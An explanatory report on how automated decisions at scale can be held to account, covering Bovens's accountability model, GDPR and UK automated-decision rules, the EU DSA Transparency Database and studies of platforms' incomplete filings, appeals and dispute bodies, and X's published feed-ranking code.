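# Meaningful oversight of automated decisions made at very large scale

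## What it means to oversee a system that makes millions of decisions

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or an item without a human considering the case. A scoring model refuses a loan within minutes, or fraud software locks a driver out of the app he works through. Platforms also use software to remove posts and order feeds, and trading firms use it to buy and sell shares. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that a French law of January 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assess someone's behaviour on automated processing alone, and that a European directive of 1995 turned the idea into a general right.

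An organisation that automates millions of decisions cannot have a person review each one, and it usually bought the software to avoid doing so. Oversight must therefore take other forms, such as publishing how the system works, letting outsiders test it, explaining outcomes to the people affected, or letting them appeal. Whether these measures make anyone accountable depends on what accountability requires.

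### Accountability

In a much-cited definition, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum (*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

When a benefits office uses software to turn down claims, the office is the actor, because nobody can fine the software or make it resign. The office must explain what it did and why to a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints). The forum can reject the explanation as inadequate and ask for more before it judges. The office may then have to repay people, or its head may lose the job.

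Scholars have argued about whether the definition of accountability should include possible sanctions, since some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever uses them, separates being held to account from providing information voluntarily. But he prefers the looser word "consequences", because many ombudsmen have no power to punish and still get people their money back.

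Under this definition, disclosure supplies at most the account, and often only part of it. Published code shows what the benefits office's software computes but not why the office thought that was the right thing to compute, and Bovens requires the actor to justify its conduct as well as describe it. Publication also does not oblige any particular forum to examine the code. This is why Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability.

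Bovens counts journalists among the possible forums and bad publicity among the possible consequences, so a company that publishes its code and is then harshly criticized in the press has arguably gone through the whole sequence. Sometimes it has, but publication alone was not enough. A reporter also had to read the code, and the company had to feel that it must reply.

### Decision points

To question a decision, a forum needs to find what settled it. Some systems have obvious decision points, places where one value, rule or threshold settles which way a case goes. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that declines benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six consecutive months. A woman who has been out of work for seven months is refused, and anyone with the code can find the line that produced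 the refusal. If the threshold were eight months, her claim would be approved.

Even this rule may especially disadvantage women on maternity leave, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out. Someone has to look at who actually gets refused to find that out, because reading the rule won't show it.

Now suppose a lender uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit past cases. A toy version takes three facts about an applicant, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes two intermediate values and a score:

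- A = 1.0 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.5 × years at address
- B = −0.5 × income + 1.0 × debt + 0.5 × years at address
- score = 2 × A − 1 × B

If A or B is negative, the network replaces it with zero. The lender approves any applicant who scores above 0.4. An applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.5 and years at address 0.2 gets A = 0.3, B = 0.3 and a score of 0.3, so the lender rejects the application.

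No single number explains why he was refused. The cut-off of 0.4 is easy to identify, but it is the same for everybody and doesn't explain why he scored 0.3. His score depends on eight learned numbers, and changing any one of them by 0.6 in the right direction would have got him the loan. The effect of these numbers also varies between applicants. For a second applicant with a high income and little debt (0.9, 0.2 and 0.2), B is negative and stops contributing to the score, so time at the same address counts twice as much for her as it did for him. Real networks have millions or billions of these numbers. Researchers can recover some of what the numbers encode, but they can't point to a single line that accounts for a decision.

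Many systems lie in between. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, learned its weights from old case records. But it is a logistic regression, roughly a weighted sum of factors, so auditors can read the weights. Amazon's abandoned résumé screener is the opposite case in the typology that Rystrøm and colleagues set out. It marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, and the bias was not in any single rule an auditor could have found. Auditors have to test the behaviour of a system like this by putting cases in and comparing the results. According to the same typology, hand-written rules can also be too complex for a person to follow when a few thousand of them interact.

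### Four instruments

Disclosure means making a system's code, rules, model or individual decisions available to the public. A reader who finds a fault can write about it or take it to a court or a regulator, but cannot order the operator to change anything. Experience with older transparency laws suggests that many of the readers will be businesses. The Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem*, an essay on the US Freedom of Information Act, notes that Congress opened government records to "any person" and that businesses now file the overwhelming majority of requests. It also notes that the Act covers only records that an agency controls, which leaves a large gap because outside vendors or partnerships supplied nearly half of the 157 uses of AI that one survey found in federal agencies. People also disagree about whether publishing algorithms is worth the trouble.

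In an independent audit, someone other than a system's operator examines it against a stated standard. The auditor may get things the public does not, such as internal records or the chance to run test cases, and can see patterns across thousands of people that none of them could notice alone. Bovens observes that public audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, and have to leave that to a parliament with power over the minister. A private auditor of a company's software is hardly in a stronger position to enforce its findings. An audit's value also depends on its standard, because a test that measures nothing can still satisfy an audit that checks whether men and women pass at equal rates.

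An explanation gives the affected person the reasons for the outcome in their own case. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), offers unusually concrete draft advice on this in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). It tells organisations that repeating the general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system found. The ICO also wants systems to keep an audit trail of the "key decision points" behind an outcome, which is easy for the six-month rule and much harder for the network.

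One way around that difficulty is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in a person's data would have changed the outcome. With a debt of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the first applicant would have scored 0.56 and got his loan. The lender can find this out by running the network again with the lower debt, without understanding how the network works. The explanation is useful to the applicant if he can pay off some debt. It doesn't show whether the lender was justified in weighing debt that way, or whether it refuses people like him more often than others.

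Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong before someone who can change it. The ICO says this reviewer should have the authority to alter the outcome, the training to understand the system's limits, and access to the original data and anything the person adds. Spot checks by the organisation don't count, because the person affected did not start them. Of the four instruments, contestation comes closest to Bovens's full relationship, with questions, a judgement and a result. But the result covers only one case, and if the reviewer works for the organisation, the forum is hardly separate from the actor.

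If the lender's software has misread a thousand people's debts, one successful appeal corrects one of them. A systemic remedy corrects every case affected by a fault, whether or not the person complained. The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often their reviewers overturn decisions, since frequent reversals may point to a problem in the system itself. Someone still has to make the organisation find the other 999 people.

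### Volume, speed and interdependence

People who say that such systems are too big to oversee may have any of three problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

The most obvious difficulty is that there are too many decisions to read. Suppose an email provider's spam filter sorts a million messages a day and a checker needs two minutes for each. Reading them all would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. The provider can check a random sample instead. If the filter gets one message in a thousand wrong, a sample of a thousand will contain about one mistake. With enough samples the provider can estimate the error rate quite well, but it still won't know which messages outside the samples were misfiled, such as a job offer sent to someone's junk folder. In one respect, though, a million automated decisions can be easier to oversee than a million human ones. A faulty rule misfires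 in the same way everywhere, so a checker who finds the fault in one case may have found it for everyone.

Fast automated decisions can cause harm before anyone reviews them. If a bank's fraud software blocks a woman's card while she is at a station buying the last ticket home, the bank can unblock it and apologise the next morning, but she will already have spent the night somewhere else. Accountability as Bovens defines it comes after the fact, although he adds that the prospect of having to answer for a decision can make an actor more careful beforehand. According to the ICO, UK organisations have up to a month to act on a challenge to an automated decision, and two months more if the request is complex. For a system that acts continuously, Rystrøm and colleagues argue for oversight while it runs, by people who can monitor it, constrain it and step in. Hiring more people to review decisions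 afterwards does not replace this oversight, which is a different activity from holding someone to account.

Interdependence is harder to see. Decisions are interdependent when the outcome for one case affects, or is computed from, the outcomes for others. For example, a popular school gives its 100 places to the children who live nearest, and a girl who lives 900 metres away comes 101st. Nothing in her own file explains the refusal, because the cut-off depends on where 100 other families live. Her counterfactual explanation ("you would have got in from 850 metres") holds only for this year's applicants. If the school measured her distance wrongly and she should have come 98th, admitting her means either removing the child in 100th place, who did nothing wrong, or adding a place. Reviewing each file separately, however carefully, would not solve this.

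The three don't always occur together. The school makes a few hundred decisions a year and has months to make them. The spam filter makes many errors, but they are mostly separate.

### The legal rules

In Europe the main rules are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo notes that most advertising falls outside Article 22.

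Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities said in 2017 that a human has to be meaningfully involved to take a decision out of Article 22, and that a token review does not count. The EU's top court added in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A credit bureau that only produces scores therefore can't say that the bank made the decision.

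Article 22 allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

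Article 15 gives people the right to access the data an organisation holds about them, which they exercise by making a data subject access request. For automated decisions under Article 22, the organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the consequences the person can expect. Courts have had to work out how much explanation that phrase requires. The right covers the person's own data, so the girl who missed out on the school could not use it to obtain the other families' addresses.

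The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps strict limits on such decisions when they use sensitive data. An organisation may make other significant decisions solely by automated means if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

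The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). In practice this shifts work onto the affected person, who now has to object to a decision that the organisation previously needed special grounds to make. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI's recommendation largely shaped the result. Huq thinks an older duty on British public authorities to inform themselves properly before deciding could apply to some of these cases.

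The EU may loosen its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests they judge abusive, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The package also proposed changes to Article 22, but the member states' first compromise draft dropped them, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February. Articles 15 and 22 remain unchanged until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

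## The European Union's public database of content moderation decisions

Under the data protection rules, each person has to ask about their own case. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services, requires a company that removes or restricts something a user has posted to send that user its reasons without being asked. If the company is an online platform, it must also file a copy that anyone can read.

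According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 17 of the DSA requires every hosting service to give the user a statement of reasons, which covers the type of restriction, the grounds for it and the facts behind it. The FAQ adds that Article 24(5) requires online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread their users' material to the public, to remove personal data from these statements and send them all to a database that the Commission runs. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) reports that the database opened in September 2023 and that the duty to give reasons has applied to platforms of every size since February 2024.

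A platform must file a statement for each "restriction", which includes deleting a video, pushing it down the feed, putting an age limit on it, stopping payments to its maker or suspending the account. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In Bovens's terms, these companies therefore face a forum that can penalize them, unlike a company that only publishes its code.

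### One record

Suppose a platform's software deletes a photograph in which a woman in Lisbon shows her mastectomy scar. In the format that the European Commission's *API and Schema* lays down, the main fields of the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Clause of the terms | Adult nudity |
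| Why the content breaks the clause | Free text, up to 2,000 characters |
| Facts and circumstances | Free text, up to 5,000 characters |
| Type of content | Image |
| Category | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions |
| Keyword (optional) | Nudity |
| Language (optional) | Blank |
| Where the restriction applies | All 30 countries of the European Economic Area |
| Date of post, date of decision | 3 March 2026, 3 March 2026 |
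| Source | Platform's own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully (the other options are "partially" and "not automated") |
| Platform's reference number | Letters and digits |

The database leaves out the photograph and the woman's name for good reason, since reprinting every deleted post would republish the abuse and private data that platforms had just taken down. But without the photograph, a reader can't judge whether it broke the nudity rule. Platforms could describe it in the free-text fields, but Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, found that platforms gave their grounds in a mechanical way that conveyed almost nothing.

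The lack of any field identifying the software is harder to defend. A reader learns that the decision was fully automated, but not which model made it, what score the photo got, or what threshold it crossed. If a platform replaced its nudity filter with a much worse one, the only trace in the next day's records might be a jump in the number of removals.

The database's format has no field for what happens after a decision. If a user appeals a removal and wins, a researcher who downloads the file will still see the post recorded as removed. The database also covers only restrictions, so when somebody reports a threat and the platform decides to leave it up, the platform files nothing.

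The platform can use its reference number to look up the original decision, so a regulator could ask to see the photo. Outsiders cannot trace it. The only identifier for content that the format accepts is a product barcode, which helps with a banned toy and not with a banned post. (Researchers can apply for more data under a separate article of the Act.)

### 245 records a second

On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements for the previous 180 days, from 367 active platforms. The platforms had marked 43% of them, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated.

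Over the 180 days, platforms filed an average of about 245 statements a second. Spending 30 seconds on each would take one person 31.7 million hours, or roughly 20,000 years at 1,600 hours a year. The Commission would need about 40,000 full-time readers to keep up.

Most of the decisions in the database have little to do with anyone's opinions. Maynard, who republishes the data more compactly in *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, warns that a few marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. The eight largest social media platforms still filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, or about 40 a second.

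A computer can count the database's records, since the fields are standardised and the Commission publishes daily files and free software for analysing them. But the public can't draw a random sample and see how many decisions were wrong, as the operator of a spam filter can, because the records don't include the posts. A sample can only show whether the platform completed the form. Researchers have therefore had to count records and compare platforms, or compare what a platform files with what it reports elsewhere.

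### What the studies found

The DSA also requires platforms to publish periodic transparency reports with totals for their moderation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared these reports with the database for its first 100 days, using 353 million records from eight large social media platforms. Papaevangelou and Votta recount that X, formerly Twitter, had filed only 466,000 records for a period in which it reported over 2 million moderation actions. Another early study, by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), examined 131 million records from 15 platforms in November 2023 and found that platforms hardly ever gave the language of the content, which the law doesn't require. Without that information, researchers can't use the database to tell whether a filter works worse in Slovak than in German.

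Papaevangelou and Votta collected 439 million records of moderation decisions by eight platforms, covering 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024. The platforms had applied 99% of these decisions across the whole EU or European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported treating some countries differently. This uniformity is less surprising because the database mainly records companies enforcing their own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 applied the platforms' own terms and conditions.

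The same study found that automation was associated with faster decisions. When people rather than software had detected a TikTok video in France, the median time to a decision was more than 30 days. Platforms may send the harder cases to people, so this doesn't show that software would have handled those videos equally well.

TikTok and X each reported about 125 million monthly users in the EU, yet over the four months TikTok filed 235 million records and X about 608,000. Either TikTok restricted content almost 400 times as often, or X left most of its decisions out of the database. X also described all its moderation as manual and same-day, although it mentioned automated tools in its transparency reports.

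Comparing the database's records with companies' transparency reports was laborious when each company laid out its report differently, so the European Commission introduced a common template. The first harmonised reports, which cover the second half of 2025, came out in early 2026. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), their categories now match the database's, so anyone can look for mismatches at scale.

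*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, May 2026) compares all 630.27 million records that eight platforms filed for those six months with the platforms' own reports.

The Act requires platforms to file records "without undue delay", but some filed many of theirs weeks after the decision. LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed on the day of the decision. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it filed nothing on 36 days. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days.

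The contradictions about automation also remained. Meta's Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their 237 million records as fully automated. X marked almost all of its records as involving no automation, although it supposedly made the decisions on the day the posts appeared. If these companies still file this way, the 43% figure on the database's front page is too low.

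The largest discrepancies were in the number of actions. The table below shows how many actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and the quality scores that Trujillo and colleagues gave each platform, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) | Score for database records | Score for report |
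|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 4.29 | 3.67 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 3.43 | 4.17 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 3.57 | 4.00 |
| X | none | 20.87 | 1.00 | 4.67 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 | 4.00 | 3.50 |

X reported almost 21 million such actions and filed no record for any of them. It submits statements only about illegal content, although Article 17 also covers breaches of a platform's terms. Some of the other gaps may be legitimate, since platforms delete a great deal of spam and the Act exempts deceptive bulk advertising from the duty to give reasons. No one can work out from the reports and records how much of those gaps the exemption accounts for.

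The scores are weaker evidence than the counts. They are weighted averages of marks for consistency and completeness, plus timeliness for the database records and formatting for the reports, and the study acknowledges that the marks involve judgement. Facebook got full marks for the consistency of its records despite the missing automated decisions, and LinkedIn scored 4.29 although its report listed 27 times as many actions as the database. X's scores are still informative, because a company that gets 1.00 for one disclosure and 4.67 for the other evidently knows how to report. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle the two disclosures.

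Platforms must also state in their harmonised reports how well their moderation software performs, but YouTube's figures show how uninformative such measures can be. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92% and a recall of 0.15%, which means the software caught only 3 of every 2,000 items that broke the rules. Accuracy can still be high if nearly everything on the site is harmless. YouTube's figures imply that about 1.1% of items break the rules, so a program that never removed anything would be right about 98.9% of the time. YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way, but outsiders cannot check.

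### Observability

Supporters of the database often defend it with the idea of observability, which Papaevangelou and Votta take from the media scholars Rieder and Hofmann. Observability means outsiders can watch how a platform behaves over time, in the public interest, and use what they see to take part in governing it. Ordinary transparency gives the public a snapshot that the company has selected and arranged. With a continuous record that anyone can download, outsiders could see that TikTok filed nothing on 36 separate days, which an annual total would not have shown.

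The best argument for the database is the case of X. Within months, researchers showed that the company's two official accounts of its own moderation could not both be complete. They needed no special access, whistleblower or court order, and other researchers could repeat the work.

Much of what platforms file is too vague to use. The most common category in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Meta gives the content type as "other" in more than 75% of its records, and Pinterest does so in all of them, usually adding only that the item was a "Pin". This is partly due to the reporting format. The list of content types has no entry for accounts, so Meta files them as "other", and a revision in July 2025 dropped the separate category for pornography and sexualised content.

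A more basic objection is that outsiders can't verify the entries. Nearly all of X's 218,000 or so records describe the content as synthetic media, which is hard to believe, but outsiders can't see the posts to check. Kaushal and colleagues call the arrangement "automated transparency" and warn that platforms may use the database merely to appear compliant. Independent auditors, whom the Act requires the largest platforms to hire, can investigate the figures further.

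Papaevangelou and Votta also worry that rules calling for fast, standardised decisions in huge numbers suit companies with industrial moderation systems and may pressure smaller platforms to moderate the same way.

So far the database has worked well for catching companies in contradictions but badly for finding wrong decisions. A platform could file perfect records on time that match its reports while its filter deleted thousands of harmless photographs. The database also lacks technical modifiability, which Papaevangelou and Votta describe as a step in observability. People who spot a fault in a moderation system cannot get it changed unless they persuade a regulator to act.

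### What changed as a result

The clearest change was that the Commission introduced a common template and revised the record format after early studies found inconsistent reports and categories. This made the 2026 comparison possible, which showed that many of the old faults remained. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to make more fields mandatory, define what counts as partly automated, and check reports automatically before publication. Automatic checks should not be difficult to add, because the database already rejects individual records that lack a required field.

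X is the obvious test of whether a published finding leads to further action. Researchers exposed the gap in X's records soon after the database opened. Papaevangelou and Votta noted in 2025 that the Commission could use such evidence in the proceedings it had started against X in 2023. X was still filing nothing about its own-initiative removals in the second half of 2025, and neither Papaevangelou and Votta nor Trujillo and colleagues report a penalty for this omission.

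The Commission has made more progress with Meta, on a matter where the database did not help. It opened formal proceedings on 30 April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), and published preliminary findings in October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, it made Meta's commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out. Meta avoided a fine by making these commitments.

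Meta's users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, where they now need between 11 and 20. People who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box for their arguments and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The database has no field for the number of clicks needed to report a post, but anyone could have counted them by trying to report one. Even so, the case will have taken almost three years from the opening of proceedings to the deadline for the new forms.

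### When users object

Under Article 20 of the DSA, users can complain directly to the platform, free of charge, without waiting for the Commission. The platform may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a European Parliament written question, asks the Commission to explain how it enforces this prohibition. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions this way in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, far more than any court could have handled.

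The harmonised reports give figures for each company. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up those for the second half of 2025 and found that platforms had reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcome they disclosed.

| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
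| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | Not disclosed |

These are not error rates, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people affected. The table also doesn't show whether YouTube makes better decisions than TikTok or is just more reluctant to change them. YouTube is strict with people who complain, and imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions across all platforms for "manifestly unfounded" complaints.

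Human moderators could probably handle the appeals. TikTok reported 5,827 moderators in 2023, according to figures Papaevangelou and Votta collected. If it still has about that many, its 15.4 million complaints come to about 20 per moderator per working day. Reviewing all 259 million actions it took on its own initiative would mean about 340 each per day. Reviewing only appeals makes the workload manageable, but it leaves out everyone who did not complain.

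A user who is still unhappy can turn to an out-of-court dispute body, an organisation that a national regulator has certified as independent under Article 21. Platforms pay most of the cost and must engage with these bodies in good faith, but they do not have to follow their decisions.

Very few people get this far. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform, but in many of these cases the platform had probably never presented its side.

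The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how this happens. The Centre is a dispute body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days it may decide in the user's favour by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made about 10,300 decisions, and 72% of them were defaults. In the other 2,900 or so, it saw the content and disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. That rate is still high, and it is a better guide to how well the platforms' decisions survive review than a rate that includes defaults, but again it covers only cases that someone thought worth disputing.

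A user who wins by default may gain nothing. More than 5,000 people brought eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but the Centre had received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of them. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they could not find the post that had triggered the suspension. This is hard to reconcile with Article 17, which obliges them to tell the user the facts behind each decision.

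Compliance depends heavily on the company. Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta. User Rights has an interest in showing that its decisions matter, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap between the two companies.

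Even users who succeed have to wait, as the Centre took 65 days on average. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude photo although it followed Meta's rules on blurring. The photographer brought a dispute in December 2025 and got the photo back in March 2026.

Dispute bodies have a major advantage over the database because their reviewers can look at the post. They also handle complaints about content that platforms left up, for which no statement of reasons exists. The Slovak association digiQ brought a large batch of such cases about posts, mostly in Slovak, attacking Roma, migrants and other groups. The Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases in which it saw the content. According to the Centre, most of the posts had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed by platforms. DigiQ chose the cases, so the percentage can't describe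 Slovak moderation in general, but it suggests a weakness that nobody could have found in the database, where the language field is optional and posts left up are not recorded.

The Centre passed examples from digiQ and two similar groups to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. By then the Centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these groups' cases, and it knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

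Meta's new text box will help people who want to dispute the deletion of a post. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and notes that they don't solve unjustified account suspensions. Suspensions are the most common subject of the disputes that users bring to the Centre.

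## X's published feed-ranking code and what can be read from a neural network

X left most of its moderation out of the EU database, but it was the first very large platform to publish detailed code for its feed, which no law required. On 31 March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, posted much of the software behind its "For You" feed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Its owner, Elon Musk, said that any interested person could now determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

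### What X published, and when

The code that Twitter published in 2023 lacked the trained model that ranked posts and the data behind that model. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing saw no sign that the code was fake but called it highly redacted and incomplete. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, described the release as little more than "transparency theater", partly because of Musk's changes to the data interface that researchers relied on.

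Musk also said that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours and that the public code would reflect substantial improvements. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the public copy has had two substantive updates since, in July 2023 and September 2025. X then published a rewritten system in a separate repository. PPC Land reports that Musk promised to update that repository every four weeks.

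| Date | Main contents | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the feed's code | Trained models, data, many settings |
| September 2025 | 65,000 new lines, including labels from X's language model, Grok | Ranking models, Grok's instructions, live weights |
| January 2026 | Code for a rewritten feed that a Grok-based model ranks | Live weights, full-size trained model |
| May 2026 | A small trained model that anyone can run, code for classifying posts | Live weights, full-size trained model |
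| August 2026 | Live weights, filters, code for training and running the ranking model | Real training data, for which X substituted synthetic data |

The release of 13 August 2026 was by far the most informative. Slashdot, quoting TechCrunch, puts the new codebase at 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. A month earlier, Musk had promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outside reviewers confirm that X runs it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). Without such a check, readers have to trust X that the public code matches the live code.

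### One post on its way to one reader

Suppose a woman in Leeds posts a photo of a flooded underpass, and a man who doesn't follow her opens the app. X (2026) documents the stages her post goes through. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), gives the numbers from the August release.

The software first has to find her post among millions. It collects recent posts from the accounts the man follows, and a neural network called Phoenix searches everyone else's. Phoenix turns his recent activity into a list of numbers and each post into another list of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get the post's score. If the lists had only two entries and his were (0.8, 0.6), a post with the list (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, and one with (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. Phoenix keeps the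 posts with the highest scores.

Simple rules then remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, posts from people they have blocked, and posts containing words they have muted.

For each remaining post, Phoenix estimates how likely this man is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The table below uses X's actual weights with invented probabilities, and leaves out several actions.

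| Action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the post | 10% | 0.4 | 0.0400 |
| Likes it | 4% | 0.5 | 0.0200 |
| Replies | 0.6% | 5 | 0.0300 |
| Reposts it | 0.5% | 1 | 0.0050 |
| Copies the link | 0.2% | 20 | 0.0400 |
| Taps "Not interested" | 0.1% | −43.2 | −0.0432 |
| Reports it | 0.002% | −234 | −0.0047 |
| Total | | | 0.0871 |

Because he doesn't follow her, the software multiplies the total score by 0.75, which gives 0.065. It would cut the score further if his feed already included other posts by her. Another component reorders the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike. If she has few followers and the post is new, X may also lift it to around 15th place.

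Her post must still pass a filter for posts that X has labelled as spam, violent, sexual and so on. Some labels hide a post from strangers but not from followers. With such a label, she would still see the photo on her profile and get likes from her regular readers, so she would not know that nobody else could find it.

She can't tell from the score of 0.065 where the photo will appear in his feed, because its place also depends on what other posts are available. X designed Phoenix, the most complicated part of the system, to score each post without regard to the other candidates, but the decisions about where to place them are interdependent. A score of 0.065 might put the photo near the top on a quiet night and leave it out of his feed during an election.

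### What readers of the code could establish

The August code contains many clear decision points, including the 48-hour limit, the 0.75 for strangers' posts and the weight of every action. Readers can criticise X for choosing these. Someone who thinks a feed shouldn't reward link-copying 40 times as heavily as liking can now object to that specific number.

Even a published number is easy to misread. Soon after the release, people claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. According to Antipov, X's developers added a note the following day explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a smaller weight would have little effect. X's documentation had given the formula in May, so anyone who read it first could have avoided the mistake.

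The probabilities are harder to explain. If Phoenix had put the man's chance of tapping "Not interested" at 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the photo's score would have dropped from 0.087 to less than 0.001. The code doesn't show why Phoenix estimated 0.1% rather than 0.3%.

Bekavac and Mayer have done the most careful reading of X's code so far, using the September 2025 version of the older repository. It has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from top to bottom, so they started from the finished feed and traced each signal back until they found how it was produced or reached the end of the published code. They also checked that the live feed could reach each piece of code, and sorted the pieces by how much a reader can learn from them.

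| What the release contains | What a reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The logic and its values | How the component behaves | The 48-hour limit |
| The logic without live values | What it does, but not how strongly | The reduction for strangers' posts |
| Only a call to an outside service | That something is decided, and what comes back | Grok's label for spam |
| Only a name | That the component exists | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

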